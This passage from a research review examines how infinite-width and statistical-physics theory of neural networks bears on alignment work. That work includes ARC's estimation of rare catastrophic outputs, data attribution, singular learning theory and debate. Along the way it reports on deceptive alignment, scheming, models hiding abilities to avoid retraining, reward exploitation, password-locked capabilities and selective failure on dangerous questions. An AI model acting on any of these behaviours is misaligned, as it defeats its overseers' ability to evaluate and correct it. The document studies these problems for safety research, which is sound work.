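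as N goes to infinity. If s = 5, for example, a random network 100 neurons wide meets the target with a probability of roughly e⁻⁵⁰⁰.

Their theorem covers fully connected networks of fixed depth whose inputs are strings of d bits. An infinitely wide Bayesian network can learn a target from a number of examples polynomial in d exactly when some network of polynomial width can compute it approximately. The proof goes back and forth between wide and narrow networks:

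- *Cloning.* Replace each neuron of a small network with many noisy copies. Only a limited number of weights per copy have to be near particular values, so a random wide network has a reasonable chance of resembling the clone, and s is small.
- *Subsampling.* Keep a polynomial number of neurons from the infinite network. Preserve their behaviour along the few directions that the data have shaped, and replace the rest with fresh random noise. The output stays almost the same on every input.

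In the lazy limit, by contrast, networks need more than polynomially many examples to learn parity, which small networks can compute. Frozen features, rather than infinite width itself, therefore cause the lazy limit's poor generalization.

The guarantee is impractical for deep networks because the polynomial's exponent grows with depth. If the bound were d^(2L) for d bits and L layers, 100 bits would require 10⁸ examples at two layers and 10⁴⁰ at ten. In *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob adds that real models are not close to the infinite-width limit, and that the theory may fail where a circuit depends on a few specialized neurons.

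### Does it learn the algorithm that real networks learn?

Alignment researchers care about the algorithm inside a network as well as its accuracy, and modular addition is the standard test. Trained networks often solve it by treating numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, the same angle as 60°, which is the position of 2. In *Mean field sequence*, Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan write that kernel methods only memorize the addition table, while mean-field theory produces the trigonometric solution without anyone reverse-engineering a network.

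Alignment researchers rely on *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023). The addition table it studies looks the same if every number shifts by a constant, and this symmetry lets the theory treat each frequency separately. As training noise falls, new likely states appear in which a neuron's weights follow a cosine wave. These cosines match those Andrey Gromov had found in trained networks.

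That is a real success, but a smaller one than Vaintrob and Greenspan describe when they call the explanation experimentally verified to extremely high precision. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically and compared the result with Gromov's earlier experiments. The calculation used every pair of numbers, so it held out no examples, and it used a special form of weight decay to make the equations tractable. The match with the cosines is at best use-novel, meaning that the result was already known but wasn't used to build the theory.

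Rubin and colleagues' own test trained networks on a cubic function of 150 inputs. Across 200 networks, the cubic part began to appear close to the noise level the theory predicted. The networks were trained on 3,000 examples, while a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 to learn the cubic part. This is stronger evidence because the theory predicted the distribution of the neurons' weights as well as the network's output.

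Vaintrob's two accounts also differ on how closely mean-field networks match real ones on modular addition. *Generalization and infinite width* says that both learn the same "clock" mechanism. A footnote in *Mean field sequence* says that one uses the clock and the other uses a related "pizza" mechanism, which works from the midpoint between two positions. The difference may matter little, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that such variants are versions of a single algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise finds that trained two-layer networks combine many frequencies by a kind of majority vote. Mean-field and real networks agree well at the level of Fourier features, but it is unsettled whether they also agree on the finer details of the mechanism.

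### Bayesian learning is not gradient descent

Vaintrob and Hänni say they do not claim that ordinary training finds the Bayesian posterior. The two can differ greatly, as they do on parity, which their theorem implies the Bayesian network learns from polynomially many examples but which is hard to learn by gradient descent. Rubin and colleagues avoided the problem by adding noise to gradient descent and running it until the network's weights followed the posterior, but developers do not train networks this way.

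Vaintrob and Greenspan reply that a dynamical version of mean-field theory describes gradient descent, and that Bayesian experiments often find the same structures. This defence is reasonable for mechanisms such as modular addition but weaker for scheming. Hubinger argued in 2022 that deception may depend on the order of events in training, because a model that understands its training before its goals are settled could start protecting the wrong goals. A Bayesian posterior describes only the end state, so it cannot represent this possibility.

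### Which conclusions depend on the theory?

| Claim | What it takes from the theory | What changes if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training resembles a random draw (Mingard and colleagues) | The Gaussian-process estimate, and its relevance to networks that learn features | The optimizer and the order of learning could make schemers much more or less common |
| Complicated circuits get little weight | Frozen features | The reassurance about scheming disappears, as it already does for rich networks |
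| Inductive bias matters at scale (Hubinger) | Double descent as an illustration | Very little, since other evidence supports it |
| Scheming deserves substantial probability (Carlsmith) | Nothing essential | Nothing, though a measured bias could raise or lower the estimate |
| Counting functions is misleading (Belrose and Pope) | Nothing beyond the fact that networks generalize | Nothing |
| Infinite networks reveal real mechanisms (Vaintrob and Hänni) | The mean-field posterior as a guide to trained networks | The theorem stands, but says little about the algorithms inside real models |

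The arguments most relevant to deception therefore depend least on infinite-width theory. The theory has been more useful for showing which shortcuts fail, such as counting functions or using a fixed kernel to model a network that learns.

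## Which safety methods and research programmes are built on the theory?

Alignment researchers have also used the theory to build tools. The most ambitious attempt is by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that wants to analyse an AI system's weights to calculate how often the system would do something catastrophic. Other researchers use the empirical NTK to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data or to find the features it has learned. Timaeus, another non-profit, uses singular learning theory, which is related to statistical mechanics, to measure how models develop during training.

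### Averaging a network's output without running it

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates this average for wide, untrained networks without running them on any inputs. The method uses the weights of a specific network and assumes that the inputs are standard Gaussian.

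The Gaussian-process limit describes a fixed input and random weights, whereas ARC fixes the weights and lets the inputs vary. In both cases, each neuron's value is nearly Gaussian when the network is very wide.

Cumulants describe the remaining difference. A layer's first-order cumulants are the means of its neurons, and its second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian, every cumulant above the second order is zero. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks the low-order cumulants through the network.

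1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every variance is 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, transform the cumulants exactly. For example, the covariance table Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. At each nonlinearity φ, approximate the new cumulants by expanding φ in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables.
4. At the last layer, read off the mean.

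In a ReLU network of width n whose weights have variance 2/n, a first-layer neuron receives a value with mean 0 and variance of about 2. After the ReLU, the average is √2/√(2π) ≈ 0.56. The mean value entering a second-layer neuron is therefore about 0.56 times the sum of its incoming weights. That sum differs from neuron to neuron, so the method has to use the actual weights.

In a network of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. Reaching a mean squared error of ε² by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each, or n²/ε² operations in total. The best version of cumulant propagation takes only about n/ε². This result holds when the depth stays fixed as the width grows, and when ε² is at most of order 1/n² but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. The proof also requires the activation function φ to be a polynomial, although most of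 the experiments used ReLUs. At width 256 with ε² = 1/65,536, sampling takes about 65,536 runs, and cumulant propagation would take about 1/256 as many operations as sampling, ignoring constant factors.

### How well does it work?

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to establish the right answers. The method did better than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than 1/100 as many operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a simpler method that spreads its samples evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of 10.

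The method's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. It was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The method's error appears to grow as Lᴷ for L hidden layers, so doubling the depth multiplies it by eight when K = 3. Sampling error does not grow this way. The method was also often slower than sampling on real hardware, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to unoptimized code.

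The results on rare events matter more for safety. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. If the true probability is 1 in 570,000, that many samples will contain no such event 99 times out of 100, giving an estimate of zero. Otherwise, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. At probabilities this low, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%.

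It also did better than a hybrid method that estimated the last layer's first three cumulants by sampling and then extrapolated. It kept its lead until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but researchers needed infinite-width reasoning to identify which extra terms the method had to track. They found these terms by analysing the error in powers of 1/n, where n is the network's width. With the terms included, the error fell as 1/nᴷ in wide networks, as predicted, but it stopped falling as the width grew when the researchers left them out.

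### From averages to deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model might behave well on every input its developers try. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that outputs 1 when a model's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output is the probability of catastrophe, and developers could train the model to lower it. But estimating that probability by sampling is impractical if catastrophes are rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

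According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), good estimates of this kind for the most advanced models should let developers catch deceptive alignment during training, even if the model looks harmless on every training input. Developers could also train the model by gradient descent on the estimate, so that it learns to avoid a disaster it has never encountered. Wu and colleagues tried this on a toy problem in which a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

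Cumulant propagation does not yet work for trained networks because it relies on high-order cumulants being small. They are small when the weights are random, but training can make particular ones large, and dropping those would ruin the estimate. *Competing with sampling* states that the method is unlikely to work even for a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to solve this by watching training, recording each piece of structure as it forms, and passing the record to the estimator as "advice". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer describes this plan and admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Real inputs are another obstacle, because nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot.

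On trained networks, a simpler method called importance sampling has so far estimated the probability of rare outputs better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for having favoured them. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), ARC's Jacob Hilton discussed experiments on transformers with one to four layers, in which both approaches did better than plain sampling.

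### The conjectures behind ARC's programme

ARC believes the result for random networks is one case of a general rule, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, for any computation with random inputs, some "mechanistic" estimator should do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the computation's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimate never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

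A stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor, would have helped replace this informal notion with a mathematical test. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But the conjecture is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, and the researchers verified the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean.

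The counterexample does not contradict the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues treat it as only a small setback. However, it leaves ARC without the simple formal test it wanted, so the principle is harder to refute.

ARC has also invited others to improve on its method through a contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026). The contest uses random networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the depth at which cumulant propagation begins to fail. Contestants may use sampling if it works better.

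Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the riskier bet that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

### Wide networks and the no-coincidence conjecture

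ARC has a second conjecture, about whether surprising behaviour always has a findable cause. For a random reversible circuit that maps 3m bits to 3m bits, the question is whether any input ending in m zeros gives an output ending in m zeros. When m is 5, there are 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros, and each has about a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that does too. If the outputs were independent, the chance that none did would be (31/32)¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 100 trillion.

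Under the computational no-coincidence conjecture, every circuit with this rare property has a short explanation that a fast program can check. The program may wrongly accept explanations for at most 1% of random circuits. If the conjecture is true, rare behaviour leaves detectable traces, which is encouraging for anyone inspecting AI systems. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, wanted a version for neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, and they used signal propagation theory to find them. If c is the correlation between two inputs at one layer, the correlation at the next is

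c_next = (a₀² + a₁²c + 2a₂²c² + 6a₃²c³ + …) / (average of φ²)

where the aₖ are the coefficients of φ in Hermite polynomials and a₀ is simply the average of φ over a standard Gaussian. For a ReLU, a₀ is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so even unrelated inputs become correlated. If a₀ = 0, unrelated inputs stay unrelated, and the correlation between other inputs fades with depth.

Dunbar and Aaronson show that, with suitably scaled weights, outputs become nearly independent exactly when φ is nonlinear and a₀ = 0. Tanh meets both conditions, as does ReLU after subtracting about 0.40 from its output. The width generally has to grow exponentially with depth, and the derivation ignores effects of order 1/n². The result comes entirely from the theory, but it only provides a setting in which to pose the conjecture. It does not settle the conjecture, and it applies to random networks rather than trained ones.

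### Tracing outputs back to training data

When a model does something harmful, developers may want to know which training examples caused it. They could find out directly by retraining the model without each suspect example, but this would take far too much compute. For a model that is linear in its weights, a standard formula gives the effect of removing an example without retraining.

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and others introduced in 2023, applies this formula to the linearization of a trained network:

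1. Compute the gradient of the network's output on every training example. The dot products of these gradients are the entries of the empirical NTK.
2. Compress each gradient with a random projection, so that it fits in memory.
3. Treat the network as a linear classifier on the compressed gradients, and calculate how much each example contributed to a given output.
4. Average the results over several trained networks.

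Park and others checked TRAK's scores by retraining networks on random subsets of the data and comparing the outputs the scores predicted with the actual outputs. With a handful of trained networks, TRAK matched methods that needed thousands.

The NTK gave TRAK a useful approximation, but later work suggests that the kernel theory is not what makes the method work. In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and others adapted TRAK to diffusion models, which generate images. They found that the scores became much more accurate when they replaced the gradient the theory calls for with ones it does not justify. In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom dropped the linearization at the final weights and differentiated through the whole training run. Their method, MAGIC, predicted the effect of removing data far better than TRAK but needed more computation for each output they traced.

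### Explaining fine-tuning

Kernels suit fine-tuning better than training from scratch. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and others used Greg Yang's Tensor Programs to extend the NTK to Adam, and compared kernel regression with real fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. The two often agreed when the researchers phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which the model had learned to do in pretraining, but they disagreed on some tasks. The theory predicts when fine-tuning should be lazy, but a developer who wants the best model still has to fine-tune it.

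Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland (2025) used the empirical NTK to follow the effect of a single fine-tuning step. They write the change in the model's log-probabilities on one prompt as the product of a term that depends on the model's current predictions, the empirical NTK between that prompt and the training example, and the direction in which the loss pushes the answer. The NTK determines how much training on one example affects the model's predictions on other prompts.

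Ren and Sutherland applied this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Researchers had noticed that the probability of the preferred answers can fall as well. Part of the reason is softmax, which converts the model's scores into probabilities. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and one training step of size 1 penalizes only the third. The scores of the other two rise in proportion to their probabilities, and the new probabilities are about 78%, 22% and 0.2%. The second answer becomes less likely even though the step didn't penalize it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely.

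Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before starting DPO, so that the rejected ones are less unlikely. This improved the results in their tests. The infinite-width limit contributes little to the explanation, since the squeezing comes from softmax and the kernel mainly tracks which prompts affect one another. It did, however, lead to a change that developers can make easily.

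### Searching for features

Interpretability researchers try to find the features a network uses, such as "this word is a plural noun". The eigenvectors of the empirical NTK are natural candidates because they are the patterns across inputs that training changes most easily. Each one also corresponds to a direction in weight space, which researchers can remove to see what the network can no longer do.

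PIRAMID, a research group that draws on statistical physics, tried this on small networks trained on modular addition. The leading eigenvectors aligned with the waves such networks are known to use, and the alignment changed fastest around the onset of grokking. Removing the corresponding weight directions reduced accuracy dramatically, much more than removing the same number of random directions.

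The group then studied Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. The kernel's directions matched independently defined grammatical features more closely than did the same number of directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a model's activations vary most.

These results are encouraging, but the comparisons were undemanding. Random directions are easy to beat, and on modular addition the researchers already knew the right features. PCA is a fairer comparison, but the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many rarely active features, and PIRAMID lists that comparison as future work. The eigenvectors come from the network's gradients after training, so the method uses the kernel without assuming that it stayed constant during training.

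PIRAMID's mean-field programme has so far produced theory and plans for tools. Like Vaintrob and Hänni, its researchers start from infinitely wide Bayesian networks that learn features, and they want to add the correlations between hidden neurons that most such theories average away. One planned test is to train a network on a known logical circuit and see whether the theory can recover the circuit's gates. Another project predicts which test examples a random-feature model will get wrong together.

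### Singular learning theory

Alignment researchers have developed singular learning theory further than any other branch of statistical physics. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe created it for models in which many weight settings compute the same function, as they do in neural networks. In such models, the weights that fit the data best form flat valleys and crossings instead of a single point.

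Its central quantity is the free energy F of a region of weight space. A Bayesian learner ends up in a region with probability proportional to e^(−F), and for a large number of training examples P,

F ≈ P × L + λ ln P

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If the volume with a loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, a single weight with loss w² has λ = 1/2, because the good weights span a width of 2√ε. With loss w⁴ the valley is flatter, and λ = 1/4. A model with d weights and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has λ = d/2, and networks usually have less.

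The formula balances accuracy against simplicity. Suppose one region has L = 0.51 and λ = 10, and another has L = 0.50 and λ = 12. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 579 and 583, so the learner is about 45 times more likely to end up in the simpler but less accurate region than in the other. With 10,000 examples, the free energies are about 5,192 and 5,111, and the learner almost always ends up in the more accurate region. This switch between regions is a phase transition, and Timaeus's researchers expect a network to acquire its abilities through such transitions.

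Singular learning theory describes a fixed network as the amount of data grows, whereas infinite-width theory takes the width to infinity. It also covers the singularities in the loss that the kernel limit removes. A linearized network trained on the squared loss has no such singularities, so its learning coefficient λ is just half the number of directions that affect the loss.

Researchers estimate λ for a trained network by letting noise move the weights, holding them near their trained values, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Edmund Lau and others checked the estimates against exact values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and others at Timaeus tracked λ while training a language model with about 3 million parameters, and divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off. Across these stages, the model first predicted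 each token from the one before, then learned common phrases, and later formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

Watching the loss curve is simpler and can reveal part of this. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads appear during a visible bump in the curve. The advantage of λ is that researchers don't have to guess in advance what the model is about to learn. That could help them spot a dangerous ability they weren't testing for, but the evidence comes from small models whose stages they could confirm by other means.

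The main objection, which Joar Skalse raised in 2023, is that the theory shows that a Bayesian learner prefers regions with a small λ, but not that the functions in those regions generalize well. Whether they do depends on which functions the architecture makes simple, and one could design a network in which useless functions have the smallest λ. Gradient descent also may not end up where a Bayesian learner would.

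The objection is strong against using the theory to explain why deep learning works, but weaker against using λ as a measuring instrument. Hoogland and others trained their model in the ordinary way, and λ still changed when the model's behaviour did. The theory defines λ and provides a way to estimate it, but the link between λ and a model's abilities rests on experiments.

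## Which parts of the theory do safety agendas leave out, and why?

Alignment researchers have built methods on cumulants and the empirical NTK, but they have made little use of the theory's best predictions, such as the depth at which plain networks stop training. Five documents give an idea of what safety researchers and funders want from theory:

- UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the agenda for the Alignment Project, through which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research
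- *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), in its parts on breaking networks into components and on predicting their behaviour
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in its parts on how developers build AI systems and what those systems may be able to do by 2030
- the research areas on interpretability and theory for which Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, invites proposals
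- Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*

The search covered eight strands of the theory. A strand counted as present if the main text named it or cited work that developed it.

Scaling exponents get the most attention. UK AISI asks what determines them and cites the manifold and quanta theories. It also cites work by Blake Bordelon and others on feature learning, which is the closest any of the five agendas comes to mean-field theory. Bengio and colleagues discuss scaling laws only as empirical regularities that may break down at larger scales. Sharkey and colleagues list the NTK among theories that had not yet helped anyone interpret networks. Coefficient Giving invites research on how real training differs from the NTK limit.

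Funders support cumulant methods. Coefficient Giving calls the estimation of rare misbehaviour one of its favourite topics for theorists, and the Alignment Project helped fund Wu and colleagues' work. Signal propagation, μP, the edge of stability and kernel learning curves appear in none of the five. Anthropic's list includes none of the eight strands.

A topic's absence from an agenda is only weak evidence that researchers consider it unimportant. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says that some topics have more detail mainly because AISI's staff and collaborators have worked on them, and it invites proposals on problems it does not list. The table therefore pairs each strand of the theory with the nearest safety question, whether or not an agenda mentions that strand.

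| Strand | Nearest safety question | Has anyone made the link? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal propagation | Does surprising behaviour always have a findable cause? | Yes, Dunbar and Aaronson, for random networks | A version for trained networks |
| μP | Do safety findings on small models hold for large ones? | Not in the five documents | Evidence that behaviour transfers, as well as learning rates |
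| Edge of stability | Has training converged, as some safety proofs require? | UK AISI asks the question but does not mention the theory | A theory for models trained against each other |
| Kernel learning curves | Which inputs will a model get wrong? | Partly, by PIRAMID, for random-feature models | Features that change, and test data unlike the training data |
| Scaling exponents | At what size will signs of deception appear? | UK AISI asks whether scaling laws could forecast this | Laws for behaviour instead of loss |
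| Mean-field theory | Which algorithm will a network learn? | Yes, Vaintrob and PIRAMID | Results for deep networks trained in the ordinary way |
| Cumulant methods | How likely is a catastrophic output? | Yes, Wu and colleagues | Trained networks and realistic inputs |
| Empirical NTK | Which features and training examples explain a behaviour? | Yes, PIRAMID and the developers of TRAK | Tests on large models against standard tools |

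### A link that nobody has made

The edge of stability is relevant to debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Some proofs that debate makes models honest assume that training has reached an equilibrium. UK AISI asks whether learning theory can detect when a model is at a local minimum, and whether some critical learning rate would guarantee convergence to an honest equilibrium. Work on the edge of stability suggests that models are often not at a local minimum, since a language model's loss still curves downwards in some directions throughout training.

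The usual threshold of 2/η does not carry over to debate, because it applies to a single loss. Suppose one player adjusts x to lower the product xy while the other adjusts y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, and each step gives

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the players are about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps, and lowering the learning rate never makes them converge. A theory of debate would need to explain what stabilizes such a game.

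### Is the theory too unrealistic?

Coefficient Giving requires theorists to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and to check their claims against real neural networks. Where possible, it prefers thorough experiments to theory for answering questions about current language models. But safety agendas leave out μP, which developers already use, and the edge of stability, which researchers have found in language models, while including cumulant propagation, which does not yet work on trained networks. Funders seem to care more about whether a theory addresses catastrophic failures than about whether it already describes real networks.

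### Averages and rare failures

Simon and colleagues say the emerging theory aims for accurate predictions of average behaviour, not rigorous bounds on the worst case, but safety researchers often need to know about the worst case. In its research agenda, UK AISI considers guarantees that a model behaves well in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Learning theory treats these failures as randomly distributed, but an advanced model might choose where to fail.

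For example, suppose ε is 0.1% and a model answers 10,000 questions, ten of which are dangerous. The guarantee allows about ten failures. If they occur at random, the chance that any of them falls on a dangerous question is about 1%. But a model that fails selectively could get all ten dangerous questions wrong and everything else right.

However, a theory of averages can describe rare events, as cumulant propagation does when it estimates the probability of a rare output. Signal propagation theory can calculate a kind of worst case, the most a network can amplify any small change to its input. PIRAMID is also working on errors at individual test points, because it expects many important failures to occur near particular clusters of training examples.

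These results cover random or otherwise simplified networks. They also leave out attackers, who search for a harmful input instead of drawing one at random. A correct estimate that one prompt in a trillion causes a disaster offers little protection if someone can find that prompt. The focus on averages is therefore a much bigger problem for deliberate failures than for accidental ones.

### Loss, goals and algorithms

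In the coin game described earlier, a perfect forecast of the agent's reward in training would not reveal which of the two goals it had learned.

Loss can also be a poor guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues give the example that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Steady progress on individual steps can also produce a jump in performance on the whole task. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

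The theory can sometimes describe what a network has learned. Mean-field theory yields the cosine waves that networks use for modular addition, and the empirical NTK's eigenvectors align with grammatical features in a small language model. The second result partly addresses Sharkey and colleagues' complaint that nobody had successfully linked the NTK to interpretability. But in both cases researchers already knew which features to look for, and neither result concerns a goal the network had learned.

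Interpretability researchers are partly responsible for the gap. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, so theorists do not know exactly what to calculate. Sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for finding features, also miss a lot. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

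PIRAMID proposes studying a case in which a network learns a feature before its loss or behaviour shows it. A theory of that delay could give developers an early warning, but so far it is only a research goal.

### Simple data

Many of the theory's calculations assume Gaussian inputs or artificial tasks. Simon and colleagues concede that researchers have found no simple way to characterize real data, even though they can inspect every training example.

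Some of the theory has already moved beyond artificial data. Kernel theory predicts errors on photographs, and Cagnetta and colleagues calculated a scaling exponent from measured properties of text. PIRAMID is developing a more realistic artificial dataset. Its examples form a few large clusters and many small ones, and a hierarchy of hidden categories determines the right answers. The dataset's scaling properties follow from known mathematics, with no settings to tune.

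More seriously, the kernel formula assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Safety failures often occur when a deployed system receives inputs unlike its training data. Coefficient Giving suggests that theorists could make progress by assuming limits on how the data can change.

The formula can already handle one kind of mismatch, where the inputs stay the same but the training labels contain systematic mistakes. This is relevant to weak-to-strong generalization, a problem on Anthropic's list in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. In one experiment Anthropic cites, researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2 to see whether it would copy GPT-2's errors.

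If the strong model behaved like a kernel, it would learn a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of each mode, whether that mode belonged to the right answer or to the supervisor's mistakes. It would copy about 1% of a mistake in a mode with λ = κ/100 and about 99% of one in a mode with λ = 100κ. Good generalization would therefore depend on the supervisor's mistakes being in modes that the strong model learns poorly. This is only a kernel calculation, but researchers could test it by measuring which modes contain the mistakes.

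### Reinforcement learning and post-training

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training. This stage includes reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that models could exploit flaws in the reward, hide abilities to avoid unwanted changes to their weights, or behave differently once deployed.

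Most of the theory assumes a fixed source of data, but in reinforcement learning the model's own choices determine what it learns from. Suppose a model gives the better of two answers with probability p, and that answer earns r more than the other. If softmax turns the difference z between their scores into the probability p, then

change in expected reward per unit of z = p(1 − p)r

This slope is 0.25r when p = 0.5 but only about 0.001r when p = 0.001, so training pushes about 250 times less strongly towards the better answer in the second case. Training therefore only weakly reinforces an ability that the model almost never shows. In kernel regression, by contrast, the speed at which errors shrink does not depend on the model's current answers. UK AISI lists extending training theories to reinforcement learning among the questions on which it knows of no earlier work.

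Ren and Sutherland's analysis of preference training shows that the empirical NTK can be useful after pretraining. But the method they studied is easier to analyse when it uses a fixed set of answers, as standard preference training does.

PIRAMID has gone further with causal perturbative elicitation (CPE), which searches for small weight changes that strongly affect behaviour. PIRAMID describes CPE as a higher-order version of its work with the empirical NTK. It applied CPE to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that showed its full abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and recovered 85% of the hidden performance. In another test, it used CPE to choose the starting point for training a model on a flawed reward. The model then did about as well on the intended task as one trained on the correct reward.

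These results suggest that theoretical ideas can help with post-training. But CPE is a heuristic search, and its success does not show that the theory can predict what reinforcement learning will do.

### Does μP matter for safety?

Some alignment researchers see no direct connection between μP and safety. Its rules keep activations and their updates at a steady size as a network widens, but provide no information about the network's goals. In their view, μP at most discourages people from using the NTK as a model of real networks.

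The best case for its relevance is that safety researchers need to forecast the behaviour of large models from small ones. UK AISI asks at what scale measurable signs of concealed goals would rise sharply, and whether simple scaling laws could predict this. To find out, researchers would have to train models of several sizes and compare them. If the larger models had badly chosen learning rates, researchers could mistake the effects of poor tuning for an effect of size.

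If a harmful behaviour appeared in 1%, 2% and 4% of answers at widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096, extending the trend would give 8% at width 16,384. But if those models were poorly tuned, and well-tuned ones would have shown 1%, 1.5% and 2.25%, the same method would give about 3.4%. μP would help researchers avoid this kind of error.

Researchers fixed a diverging language model by using μP to study a much smaller one, which is a partial precedent for studying harmful behaviour in small models. But divergence is a failure of optimization, and harmful behaviour may not transfer in the same way. Nobody has shown that behaviour stops changing at as small a width as the best learning rate does. A small model may also lack an ability that the behaviour requires, such as telling a test from real use.

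The case for μP is therefore reasonable but indirect, and it applies equally to other scaling rules that keep models of different sizes well tuned. Researchers could test it by training two sets of small models, one with μP and one with the same learning rate at every width, and checking which set gives the more accurate forecast of a behaviour in a large model.

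## Is further investment in this theory justified for alignment?

Alignment researchers have so far gotten a few tools from this theory, and more connections to their work that are still unfinished. The argument for investing more therefore depends on how useful the theory could become, and on whether that could happen in time.

### The case for a science of learning

Simon and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers, make the fullest argument that a mature theory is on its way. They call it learning mechanics, because they expect it to describe training much as physics describes motion, and they point to five kinds of evidence:

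- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Limits such as infinite width make other networks tractable, and revealed the split between lazy and rich training.
- Simple laws describe some overall measurements, such as loss and sharpness.
- Theorists have worked out what some hyperparameters do and how to adjust them as a network grows.
- Networks with different designs and training data often end up alike.

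The solvable cases include deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. Take the smallest one, with two weights u and v whose product a = uv should match a target s. If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, the product follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, but it speeds up sooner for a larger target. Starting from a = 0.001, the network gets halfway to a target of 10 at time 0.46, but halfway to a target of 1 only at time 3.45. A model with a single weight that starts at zero gets halfway to either target at time 0.69. Depth therefore makes a network learn the strong patterns in its data well before the weak ones. Similarly, nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

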